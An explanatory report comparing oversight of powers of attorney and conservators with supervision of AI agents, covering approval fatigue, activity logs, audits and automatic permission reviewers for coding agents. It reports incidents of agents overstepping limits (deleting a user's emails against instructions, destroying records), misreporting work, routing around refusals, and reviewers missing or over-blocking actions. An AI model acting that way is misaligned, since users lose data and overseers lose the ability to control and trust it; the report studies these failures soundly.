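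Approving an overreach can be reasonable, because a principal may welcome something she didn't originally ask for, such as a phone call to confirm a flight. Everyone in the rules group who got a prompt about the call approved it, as did 88% of those who judged every action. The groups still differ when the call is excluded. Participants approved 61% of the other overreach prompts in the rules group, 40% with automatic review and 32% when they judged every action.

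Some participants also approved things they had earlier ruled out. Before the day began, they had answered questions about similar actions, such as whether an assistant should read their private messages without being asked. In the rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts that concerned something they had said should never happen. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or found it harder to refuse a specific request than a general idea.

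Participants missed their clearest chance to prevent overreach when they set the rule for access to private information. Both of the assistant's actions in this category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without disrupting the day's tasks. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Participants couldn't know what the assistant would do later, and a firm rule might have blocked something useful. Principals who grant a power of attorney have the same difficulty when they decide whether to add conditions.

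People in all three groups felt equally in control. An interface that made users feel safe could therefore do well in a customer survey and still let more overreach through.

These results come from a simulated day in which nobody could lose money or have their messages read, and the average session took 11 minutes. People might refuse more often if the bank account were their own, or less often after six months of prompts. A longer trial might favour rules, because people write them once and could save time on prompts for months. The four categories were broad, which may have led people to choose "ask" when they would have accepted narrower rules, such as a spending limit. The automatic reviewer referred every overreach to the user, but a real one would miss some.

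### Approval fatigue among programmers

Programmers have had more practice than most people at approving an agent's actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee, describing a job due in three hours, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards.

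About three-quarters of them did look more closely at requests to change or delete something or to gain extra privileges. And 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which someone like Ellen has to do if she wants help with her paperwork.

These answers come from volunteers describing their own habits, and people may overstate how careful they are. Anthropic's data on actual use show that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, August 2026). Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%.

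A better way to test whether people are paying attention than measuring their approval rate is to include dangerous requests and see whether they refuse them. A high approval rate alone doesn't show inattention, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Hyrax, a software company, describes such a test by Anthropic, in which people caught a dangerous command only 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

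Programmers call this decline approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve after many prompts. But fatigue can explain only part of the result, because even early in a session people missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Many may not have recognised the danger. The test came from a company that was replacing manual approval with an automatic reviewer, which caught 89% of the same commands.

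It is hard to tell how quickly fatigue would affect Ellen. At one prompt a day, she would reach her fiftieth in seven weeks. She might be less tired than a programmer who gets 50 in an afternoon, but she would probably know less about what she was approving.

Some users avoid the prompts altogether. Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission prompt, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes that setting as unsafe in most situations. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. Among users with 750 sessions of experience, the share was over 40%, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

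Anthropic attributes the increase to growing trust. That may be right, since a user who has watched an agent do good work hundreds of times has some reason to rely on it. But a tired user would behave the same way. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit or a deadline rather than a real preference. Software like Wu and colleagues' predictor could therefore learn to approve the kinds of requests a user was too tired to read.

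### How far design can help

Dementia is usually permanent, and no form or law can restore a principal's ability to supervise, so lawyers can only arrange for someone else to do it. Inattention is easier to change. In Yan's experiment, people approved between 40% and 67% of the overreach prompts depending on the design, even though the descriptions of the actions were identical. The rules made matters worse in that case, but the size of the difference suggests that a better design could also help.

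An agent could ask for approval less often, and about larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users, who approve nearly every individual prompt, reject 39% of the plans the agent puts forward. Plans may simply contain more to disagree with, but they also give the user something she can judge. Ellen would find it easier to assess a plan to switch to a two-year internet contract than six separate requests to open pages and send forms.

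Yan proposes showing users examples of what an "ask" rule would send back to them before they choose it. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could offer a rule that allows messages only to that person. For actions that can be undone, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel. Salerno and colleagues would have each prompt state whether the action can be reversed. Neither study tested these ideas.

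Stricter rules would also need software that applies them correctly. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort 120 software tools into categories from their names and descriptions. The model missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. A user might therefore forbid deletions and still lose a file because the software misclassified a tool that deletes files.

Even an attentive user can fail as a supervisor if the agent doesn't respect her answers. One of the practitioners refused several requests from a coding agent. It stopped asking and switched to another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Yan recounts a worse case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting emails from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. She was paying attention,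 but she also needed a control that could halt the agent.

Supervision takes effort under any design, however. People delegate work because they don't want to do it themselves, and watching every step uses up much of the time they hoped to save. One practitioner complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. The care home residents in Queensland who were glad to stop thinking about their bills felt much the same. Better prompts can't make a user want to supervise, but they can direct her limited attention to the decisions that matter most.

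Lack of understanding may also be harder to fix than lack of attention. In the practitioner survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but almost half of the people interviewed at length said they understood only partly or not at all. Like the Australian principals, users who overestimate their knowledge are unlikely to look for the explanations a better interface offers.

### When the user loses capacity too

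Neither Yan nor Salerno and colleagues studied users with dementia. If Ellen develops it, her ban on touching the savings account would still work if the software enforced it, but her "ask" rules would not. The agent would still prompt Ellen before buying something, and the software would treat a confused tap on "approve" as her permission. If she ignored the prompt, the agent would wait, which is safe for a new television but not for a payment she needs to make. In Yan's experiment, 81% of the rules were "ask" rules, so most of the protection those people had chosen depended on their staying well.

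Ellen might plan to tighten the rules or disconnect the agent when her memory starts to fail. Mrs S, an 82-year-old widow in the study by Setterlund and colleagues, had a similar plan. She understood enduring powers in detail but didn't want to sign one yet, because she was sure she would know when she could no longer manage her affairs. The researchers pointed out that she might never have this moment of clarity.

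Other people may also take longer to notice that something is wrong. In the Queensland files, closer scrutiny usually began with odd behaviour or a family conflict. An AI agent would not quarrel with Ellen's relatives, and its letters would still be in good English. Her daughter might once have been alerted by a pile of unopened envelopes on the kitchen table, but there would be no pile if the agent were doing the paperwork.

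## Accounts, activity logs and audits

Someone who wasn't watching an attorney at the time can still check the attorney's work afterwards, as long as the attorney kept records and she has a right to see them. American law treats keeping records and showing them as separate duties. Under section 114 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an attorney must keep a record of everything received, spent and transacted for the principal, unless the document provides otherwise. But the attorney doesn't have to show that record to anyone until a court orders it or one of these people asks:

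- the principal
- a guardian, conservator or other fiduciary acting for her
- a government agency with authority to protect her welfare
- after her death, her personal representative (the executor, if she left a will) or a successor to her estate.

The attorney then has 30 days to comply or to explain in writing why more time is necessary, and another 30 days after that.

The drafters kept the list short because they thought a principal with capacity should decide who sees her finances. This protects a woman who doesn't want her children discussing what she spends. If she loses capacity, another fiduciary can take over the right to ask. But people sign durable powers largely to avoid having a guardian, so many principals have no fiduciary besides the agent. When one of them loses capacity, she can no longer use the right to ask, and the agency that also holds it probably doesn't know the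 power exists.

Mrs F in Oregon was in this position, and officials had no reason to ask her grandson for accounts until a payment bounced. Even after a principal dies, the attorney's records may go unchecked, because an attorney who is also the executor is the person entitled to demand them.

A relative who isn't on the list may be able to ask a court to review the attorney's conduct. She needs some evidence to justify going to court, and the best evidence is often in the accounts she can't see.

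Some states have changed the rule. In Utah, according to FindLaw, an "interested person" can demand the records once the principal is incapacitated. The West Virginia Legislature added a provision on what a court may do if the attorney refuses. A principal can also write her own rule, such as requiring her son to send his sister a copy of the accounts every January. Only the January rule works when nobody suspects anything, because the sister gets the accounts without asking.

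### What the court study proposed

Keilitz and colleagues looked at what courts could do once an attorney's conduct comes before them. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts, including judges, specialists in elder law and people who had helped draft the Uniform Act. They learned that courts in some places examined attorneys' accounts much less strictly than guardians' annual reports. Several experts complained that the lack of a standard form made it hard for a judge to spot anything odd quickly.

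The study formally recommended standard templates and strict limits on extensions. Individual experts suggested that attorneys should normally have no more than 30 days to produce accounts after a court order. They also suggested that court staff check that the figures add up, that the spending fits the principal's circumstances and that the supporting documents are attached. Staff could ignore a rounding error but should look more closely at a discrepancy above some threshold, such as $1,000. One trial judge wanted money for random audits like those of the Internal Revenue Service.

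A Colorado court had reportedly drafted an order that covered much of this. It required the attorney to provide the date the power took effect, a record of every transaction, a list of assets and debts, copies of bank statements and other documents, and a statement of all gifts to the attorney or the attorney's family. The gift statement is useful because an attorney who omits a gift has made a false statement to a court, which is harder to excuse than a missing receipt.

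These are experts' opinions, and the study didn't test them. The researchers found the experts by asking each one to recommend others, which can favour people who already agree. Most of the proposals take effect only after a court has ordered accounts, so they don't help a principal whose attorney nobody has questioned.

One suggestion does address that problem. The experts wanted judges to look for misuse in cases that are officially about something else, such as a care home suing an old woman over unpaid fees. If she had always paid on time before, the judge could ask who controls her money and whether that person has records. Frequent cash withdrawals in place of cheques to named businesses would be a sign of possible misuse.

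The obvious alternative is to make every attorney file annual accounts. The experts wanted to keep powers of attorney cheap and private, and some feared that intrusive monitoring would discourage relatives from serving and so push more families into guardianship. Handling the accounts would also be an enormous amount of work. If one in ten of the powers registered in England and Wales covered finances and were in use, the Office of the Public Guardian would receive more than a million accounts a year.

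### Deputies report every year and attorneys don't

The agency already reads annual reports from court-appointed deputies. Attorneys in England and Wales file no routine accounts, although the agency can ask for them during an investigation.

In a recent case described by the Office of the Public Guardian, a local authority suspected a principal's attorneys of neglecting her and making large gifts from her money. The attorneys refused to produce accounts, so the agency got records from financial institutions. It found that the principal was in debt and concluded that someone had probably misappropriated her money. The court revoked both powers of attorney, but the agency had looked at the records only because the local authority complained.

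Deputies have to explain their decisions and finances whether or not anyone complains. In 2025–26 the agency had a supervision caseload of 66,486. On average it obtained a deputy's annual report 31 working days after the reporting period ended, within its target of 40. It then took 22 working days to review the report, against a target of 15, and attributed the delay to staffing and the growing caseload. If a deputy took money on the first day of the reporting year, it would therefore typically be about 14 months before an official finished reviewing the report for that year. The person under the deputyship pays for the supervision through an annual fee.

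Comparing deputies with attorneys wouldn't show whether these reports make deputies more honest, because the two groups differ in other ways. A principal picks her attorney, often years before she needs one, while a court picks a deputy after she has lost capacity. Some deputies are solicitors or local authorities, who can charge for the work and face stricter expectations. Some people have a deputy because a court removed an attorney who abused their trust, so their families may already have been in conflict when the deputy took over.

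Detection differs too, so if the agency found more misconduct among deputies, the reason might be that it reads their reports. To measure the effect of routine accounts, it would have to require them from randomly chosen attorneys, and investigate those attorneys as carefully as a similar group not required to file them.

### The form that didn't detect misuse

The US Social Security Administration has collected routine accounts on a far larger scale. When someone can't manage their own benefits, the agency appoints a representative payee, a person or organisation that receives the money and must spend or save it for them. Most payees are relatives. For years nearly all of them had to fill in an annual form on how they had used the money.

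Congress ordered a study of the system, which led to the National Research Council's *Improving the Social Security Representative Payee Program* (2007). Interviewers spoke to more than 5,000 payees and about half of their beneficiaries. Most payees seemed to do the job well, and almost 95% of beneficiaries were satisfied with them. In practice, though, the agency accepted a payee's form as long as the total spent roughly matched or exceeded the benefits received. It stored the forms as images, so nobody could analyse the figures, and didn't check the work of the clerks who processed them.

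The study concluded that the agency "does not discover misuse by using the annual accounting form". Payees could easily learn that plausible figures, true or not, would satisfy the agency. The study called the process an "empty threat", and one payee called the agency a "toothless tiger". The form may still have deterred some people, but less so once they noticed that nothing happened afterwards.

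Officially, fewer than 0.01% of payees misused money. The agency's inspector general had audited small random samples and never found a case. Those audits are weak evidence of honesty, because small samples can easily miss rare misuse. If 0.2% of payees were misusing money, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 82% of the time.

The National Research Council committee tried a different method. It chose 15 characteristics from the agency's records that might indicate a higher risk, such as a prison sentence, frequent changes of address or living apart from the beneficiary. It gave each payee a point for every one that applied and found 288 high scorers. The committee then summoned 99 of them, in six states, to interviews with a financial specialist and a social scientist, who went through their records. Four couldn't be found and 19 didn't turn up, although the letter said attendance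 was mandatory. The other 76 fell into these groups:

| Type of payee | No misuse | Misuse | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed guardian or similar | 27 | 2 | 7 | 36 |
| Group home operator | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Other | 10 | 7 | 6 | 23 |
| All | 43 | 16 | 17 | 76 |

Inspectors found that 21% of these payees had misused money, and they couldn't rule out misuse by another 22%, in many cases because the payee had brought too few records or none. The committee estimated that similar investigations of the payees it studied would find that about 7,000 of them, or 0.2%, had misused money. This estimate could be too low because it left out mothers of child beneficiaries, who were the largest group in a separate study of known misusers.

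The committee credited both its scoring system and its interviewers with this success, but the evidence for the interviewers is stronger. Nobody interviewed a group of low scorers in the same way, so the results can't show how much of the misuse thorough interviews would have found without the scores.

Court-appointed payees had the best records and the lowest rate of proven misuse. The committee thought courts' stricter demands explained the good records, but many of these payees were also lawyers or had staff to do the paperwork. Good records didn't guarantee honesty. One lawyer had withdrawn $600 from a beneficiary's account for himself. He readily admitted it and explained that the balance was over the permitted limit, so the state would otherwise have taken the money.

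Other payees misused money without getting rich. A woman who looked after three elderly people at home pooled all their benefits and spent them on food, medicine, outings and her own car. She kept no records, and her household depended on the money.

The committee wanted the agency to redesign the annual form and audit high-risk payees. It also proposed a trial of debit cards linked to a bank account for each beneficiary. The bank would record what the payee spent, and the agency might eventually be able to drop the form.

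In 2018, Congress dropped the form for many payees. They remain subject to site reviews, according to the Social Security Administration's *Payees Exempt from the Annual Accounting Requirement* (2023). The exempt group includes spouses and custodial parents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025). Exempt payees must still keep records and show them on request. State advocacy organisations visit certain types of payee every three to four years, look at financial records and may interview the beneficiary.

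Dropping a useless form for parents removes little protection. But parents who no longer have to report are the group in which the earlier study found the most known misusers. Mothers made up more than half of all payees, so their number among the misusers doesn't prove that they were unusually dishonest. Still, with so many misusers in this group, site reviews would have to include some of these parents to be a better safeguard than the form was.

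### Checking accounts against the bank's records

Minnesota comes closer to a system that could detect a false account. According to *Implementation Guide for Modernizing Conservatorship Monitoring* (Boyko, Holt and colleagues, 2019), all conservators there must enter each transaction in an online system. A central team of auditors checks the first annual account, and then one every four years, against bank statements, receipts and invoices. Other court staff review the accounts for the years in between and those of smaller estates. In 2015 conservators filed 5,575 accounts, covering $909 million in assets.

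The auditors score each account, and a 4 means they are worried about a financial loss. In 2017 they added a 5 for conservators who don't respond to requests for documents. That sensibly addresses the problem of the 19 absent payees, because a conservator can no longer avoid a bad score by not responding. When auditors document a loss caused by the conservator's conduct, judges most often remove the conservator and order repayment.

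Bank statements matter because a false accounting can still add up. A conservator who spends $250 on groceries and withdraws $150 for himself can report $400 for groceries. The total would be correct, but the bank statement would show the withdrawal. Omissions are harder to spot, so the National Center for State Courts' *Accounting Red Flags* tells reviewers to look for income, such as a pension, that appeared in earlier reports but is now missing, and for accounts in the conservator's own name.

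Boyko and colleagues also tried to automate the search. They used 17 months of Minnesota data to find ten warning signs, including round-number transactions, spending on restaurants and the number of bank accounts. On new cases, the signs picked out accounts with higher audit scores but couldn't reliably separate those with a score of 4 from the rest. The researchers advised against building them into the software. They suspected several causes, including that conservators had entered the data themselves and categorised the same expense in different ways. Conservators who steal can also misdescribe their spending, which makes the theft harder for an algorithm to detect.

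Audits against bank records also have limits. The Minnesota newspaper Star Tribune reviewed court files on more than 100 conservatorships with the worst score, plus other contentious cases, and noted that a clean audit doesn't always mean a conservatorship is going smoothly. A payment to a care home for a month of care it provided looks fine on a bank statement, even if the care was terrible.

Courts also have to notice when an account is missing. Reviewers in Texas found that 41% of the guardianship cases they examined were out of compliance with reporting requirements. In 3,390 cases, the person under guardianship had died without the court's knowledge. According to the Texas State Auditor's Office, the reviewers also came across guardianships that were missing from the state's database and failed to tell the courts concerned.

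The accounts in Social Security, Minnesota and Texas all came from people who were appointed by an agency or court and knew that someone might check. Attorneys have less reason to expect a check, so their records are probably worse. A daughter whose brother is their father's attorney, and who can see only one document, should still ask for the bank statements rather than her brother's summary of them.

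### What an agent's log records

Keeping records is far easier for an AI agent than for an attorney, who has to find receipts and remember what each cheque was for. The software that runs the model can automatically save each tool call, its time and the reply in an activity log. The agent's summary, such as "I've paid your bills and sorted out the internet", is a separate text that the model writes afterwards.

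The log is usually the better evidence, but it has gaps. If a coding agent runs a small program that deletes 40 files, the log may contain one line for the program and none for the files. If the agent sends an email, "sent" in the log may mean only that the email provider accepted it.

The log's location also matters. A log stored among the files that a coding agent can change is no safer than the other files. Keeping the log on a separate system, where the agent can only add entries, would protect it from both accidents and an attacker who had taken control of the agent.

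Consumer products give users some of this. Meta promises Muse users a "complete audit trail", and the Sentinel, which checks Muse's actions, is well placed to supply one. But "complete" is ambiguous, and a user might want to know which emails the agent read and sent, how long Meta keeps the record and whether she can download it. A log that detailed would reveal much about her private life, so it would need protection from thieves and curious relatives.

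Sometimes the useful record is one most users would never look at. When Claude created email drafts without asking, Michael and Roesner used the browser's log to identify something engineers could fix, which Claude's own explanation did not reveal.

### Whether to believe the agent's own report

A language model produces its summary the same way as any other text, and the summary can be fluent and wrong, as in some of the incidents Zhong and colleagues studied. The Replit agent that destroyed records in 2025 told its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

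Models can also report work they never did. In April 2025 the research non-profit Transluce described tests of an early version of OpenAI's o3 model that had no way to run code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and in one conversation it said it had used a laptop. When asked for more detail, it tended to invent more. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the tests don't show how often current agents do this.

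A model's written reasoning is not a full account of why it acted, either. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to exam questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models' reasoning may disclose more, but users should still treat an agent's reasoning as a clue and check the action itself.

An attorney who falsifies accounts usually has something to hide, so relatives can look for a motive. An AI agent can write a false report without one, for instance because a tool returned an unclear reply and "payment complete" was the most likely next sentence. This makes its errors harder to predict. A dishonest attorney will probably report the water bill correctly and lie about the large withdrawal, while an agent might be wrong about either.

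### One month of Ellen's paperwork

Suppose Ellen's agent sends her a summary at the end of March. It lists three paid bills, for a total of $304, and a discount on her internet service. She compares it with her bank statement and the "Sent" folder of her email:

| Agent's summary | Bank or email record |
|---|---|
| Paid electricity, $118 | Two payments of $118, a minute apart |
| Paid water, $46 | One payment of $46 |
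| Paid home insurance, $140 | No payment |
| Got $15 a month off the internet bill | An email accepting a new two-year contract |

The electricity company's website was slow, so the agent tried again and paid twice. The insurer's website rejected the card, and the agent mistook the error page for a receipt. The summary mentioned a real discount but left out the contract that came with it.

According to the bank, Ellen spent $282 on these bills, only $22 less than the agent reported. If she compared just the totals, as the Social Security Administration did with its forms, she might assume the difference was a small fee or refund. To find the $118 overpayment and the unpaid $140 insurance bill, which nearly cancel out, she has to compare the payments one by one.

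She needs the email to find the contract, because accepting it cost nothing that month and so didn't appear on the bank statement. But the "Sent" folder isn't fully reliable, since an agent with permission to delete mail could remove the message. The internet company's copy of the contract is safer because the agent has no access to it.

Neither record would show her what the agent had read. If it opened her old tax returns while looking for the insurance policy, only its own log might contain a trace. If she and the agent use the same card, the bank statement may not show which of them made each purchase. Giving the agent a separate card or card number would prevent this and make the monthly comparison much quicker.

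### Reading 600 entries a month

At 20 tasks a day, Ellen's agent would complete about 600 tasks a month, each with several tool calls, and she uses the agent to avoid reading through this kind of detail. If the agent overreached in six of those tasks and she checked ten at random, she would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the six.

She would do better to look at the few tasks where a mistake could hurt her. A monthly page might list payments to anyone new, duplicate payments, expected bills that didn't arrive, permanent deletions, and messages that accept an offer. Ordinary software could find most of these by comparing the log with the bank's and the email provider's records. Finding the accepted offers would probably take a language model, which could miss some.

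This is the same idea as the committee's search for high-risk payees. Minnesota's warning signs had to rely on what conservators typed in, but Ellen's could have the important advantage of coming from records that neither she nor the agent wrote. Her warning signs would still need testing on months when nothing went wrong as well as months when something did. Otherwise nobody would know how many false alarms to expect, and Ellen might learn to ignore the page.

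If Ellen develops dementia, the page would keep arriving in her inbox, where the agent would sort and file it with the rest of her mail. Her daughter can use the power of attorney to get statements from the bank, but the log is in Ellen's account with the agent's maker. While she is still well, Ellen should arrange for her daughter to get a copy of the page.

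## Appointing a second agent or reviewer

A daughter who gets copies of the accounts may spot a bad payment, but only after the money has gone. A principal who wants a stronger check can give a second person a formal role, and the protection depends on which role she chooses:

| Arrangement | What the second person can do |
|---|---|
| Co-attorneys who must act together | Block a decision by refusing to agree |
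| Co-attorneys who may act alone | Act without the other, but not stop the other |
| Successor | Nothing until the first attorney stops acting |
| Outside reviewer | Read the accounts or approve large payments, but not spend money |

A successor takes over if the attorney dies or resigns, but doesn't check the attorney's work. An outside reviewer, such as an accountant, has only the role the document gives them, for instance approving any payment above $10,000.

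### Who has to agree

Suppose a widow appoints her son and daughter as her agents and doesn't say whether they must act together. Under section 111 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, either could sell her house without the other. In England and Wales, both would have to agree, because Part 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats an appointment as joint unless the document says otherwise.

According to the official comment reprinted in Justia's *2024 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2024), the American drafters chose their rule to discourage people from signing a separate, overlapping power for each child. They also wanted to help attorneys deal with outsiders who hesitate to accept the word of only one of them. New Hampshire's legislators reversed the rule, requiring co-attorneys to act jointly unless the document provided otherwise, according to Justia's *2019 New Hampshire Revised Statutes*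 (2019).

The drafters still thought it usually wiser to name one attorney and one or more successors than to name co-attorneys. With co-attorneys, a principal who can still supervise has two people to watch instead of one, and after she loses capacity they may fight for control of her and her property. Requiring them to agree on everything can also cause problems, especially if they live far apart or see things differently.

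English principals can have their attorneys act jointly, "jointly and severally" (together or alone), or jointly for some decisions only, such as selling the house. Most choose "jointly and severally" because it is the most flexible, according to the official guide, *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney*. Joint attorneys can't make a decision unless they agree on it. If one of them dies or loses capacity, the other can no longer make joint decisions unless the principal has planned for this, for example by naming a replacement. In Ireland, the *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* lets the remaining attorney carry on unless the document rules it out.

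### A duty to report, but not to look

Section 111 also requires an attorney to act on another attorney's misconduct. If the widow's son knows that his sister has breached her fiduciary duty, or is about to, he must tell their mother. If their mother has lost capacity, he must take reasonable steps to protect her. If he does nothing, he is liable for the foreseeable losses he could have prevented.

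But the duty applies only to what he actually knows. Unless the document provides otherwise, he doesn't have to monitor his sister, and he isn't liable for a breach he didn't join in or conceal. A son who reads the bank statements every month therefore takes on a legal risk he could avoid by not reading them.

To prevent a theft, a second attorney has to hear about the payment in time, be able to block it, and care enough to check it. Suppose the son asks his sister to approve $20,000 for a new roof. If all she has is his text message, her approval adds little protection. She needs to see the roofer's quote or, better still, call the roofer. Her refusal also stops the payment only if the bank won't pay without her approval.

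A daughter appointed as second agent may have a reason to check the first if she hopes to inherit, but that hope can also make her refuse things her mother needs. In *Re PL*, one of the Court of Protection judgments that Dalley and colleagues studied, a daughter expected her siblings to block a shower and stairlift for their father if they became joint deputies.

### Passive, complicit and deadlocked attorneys

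Some co-attorneys in the judgments were, in the researchers' words, "wilfully or lazily ignorant" of what the others were doing, such as the grandson in *Re SM*, who left his mother to handle his grandmother's money. Others shared the proceeds. In *Re EL*, a daughter received £22,553 from her mother's account and a son £19,926. The Public Guardian's investigator reported that both thought of the money as their inheritance and felt entitled to take some of it early, so requiring both signatures would have made no difference.

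In *Re EG*, the local council discovered the misuse almost by accident. Police found an old woman wandering at night and alerted the council, which learned that £75,000 of her money had passed to her family. Her daughter claimed that her mother had made the gift while she still had capacity, but the daughter had signed the cheques herself, as attorney. Senior Judge Lush found that the daughter and another attorney had breached their duties.

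Such cases suggest that two relatives may not be independent checks. Most attorneys are relatives of the principal, so two of them may well have the same ideas about who the money belongs to. A relative outside the arrangement isn't necessarily a better guardian. The two sisters in *Re OL* had a brother who wanted to replace them as their mother's deputy. Lush sensed that he wanted partly to rescue his own inheritance and partly to get revenge.

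Honest attorneys can also fail by not reaching a decision. In the Office of the Public Guardian's 2025–26 example, the principal nearly lost her care home place while her attorneys debated how to pay the fees. The agency doesn't say whether they had to act jointly. If each could act alone, either could have arranged to defer the fees, but a brother may be reluctant to act while his sister is still deciding. Families can't count on the agency to intervene quickly, because its investigations that year took an average of 198 working days, against a target of 70.

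Neither the agency's figures nor the study by Dalley and colleagues compares misuse under sole and joint appointments, so they can't show whether a second attorney reduces abuse. The agency could try to compare them, since the form records how the attorneys must decide. But joint appointments might produce more complaints even if they led to less theft, because a co-attorney can report misconduct that would stay hidden under a sole attorney.

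### How an automatic reviewer works

For AI agents, the second attorney is increasingly another AI model. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. When the agent proposes an action that could do damage, a separate model allows or blocks it. After a block, the agent can look for a safer way to do the job, but the decision returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

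The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that leans towards blocking. Any action it flags goes to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding whether to block it. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 routine actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

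Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It's as if the widow's daughter had to judge the roof payment without hearing her brother's reasons. Anthropic also hides the results of the agent's tool calls, because they could contain an attacker's instructions. So if the agent asks to cancel a computing job by its number, the reviewer may not be able to tell whose job it is.

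### Tests on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's reviewer on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of those outside its authority went ahead, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without review. Even among the 160 actions it did assess, the reviewer allowed 70.3% of those outside the agent's authority and blocked 31.9% of those within it.

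In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same benchmark on newer versions of three products:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

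These figures show that the reviewers struggled to tell good actions from bad. In Codex and Qwen Code, the reviewers blocked a larger share of the authorised actions than of the others, although the differences could be due to chance. The figures can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only the actions its own agent proposed.

The reviewers' mistakes were understandable, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to certain tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. A careful human reviewer might have approved the deletion too.

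Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. Wrongly blocked actions fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

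A clearer grant thus helped more than a second opinion on a vague one. Real users won't do quite as well, because the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, while a user may forget a limit or get it wrong. The benchmark is also much harder than ordinary work, so we shouldn't expect reviewers to miss most bad actions in daily use.

A stronger reviewer did not make up for the missing sentence. When a more capable model from the same company reviewed the actions, misses rose slightly for both Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the new model refused to answer any of the 197 questions that reached its second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of tasks, wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. A joint attorney who never returned calls would cause the widow a similar problem.

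Reviewers can also recognise a limit and still not enforce it. In one run with the extra sentence, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Most of its explanations mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A co-attorney who knows a gift is outside the rules may let it pass for the same reason.

### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

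A second reviewer helps only if it catches bad actions that the first misses. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of bad actions. The chance that both miss a bad action is then 10% multiplied by the chance that the second misses an action the first has missed. If the second also misses 10% and their errors are independent, that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the second misses everything the first misses, it is 0.1 × 1, or 10%, the same as with one reviewer.

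The rule for combining their answers matters as well. Suppose each reviewer also wrongly blocks 5% of good actions:

| Rule | Bad actions that go ahead | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 1% | 9.75% |
| Both must approve, identical errors | 10% | 5% |
| Either may approve, independent errors | 19% | 0.25% |

Requiring both reviewers to approve resembles a joint appointment. It stops more bad actions but nearly doubles the number of good ones blocked. At 20 tasks a day, Ellen's agent would be needlessly blocked about twice a day instead of once. Letting either reviewer approve is closer to a "jointly and severally" appointment. Fewer good actions are blocked, but a bad action needs to get past only one reviewer.

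Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers shows how much real errors overlap. The automatic reviewer missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's. The testers and the reviewer together missed 110 commands, or 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the reviewer alone. The numbers are small, but they suggest that adding an inattentive person to a good reviewer prevents very few errors.

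Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, accepted that automatic review is better than asking people to approve every step, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. Anthropic had some of the testing done by Apollo Research, a British safety company, which attacked the reviewer with artificial examples. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of this improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

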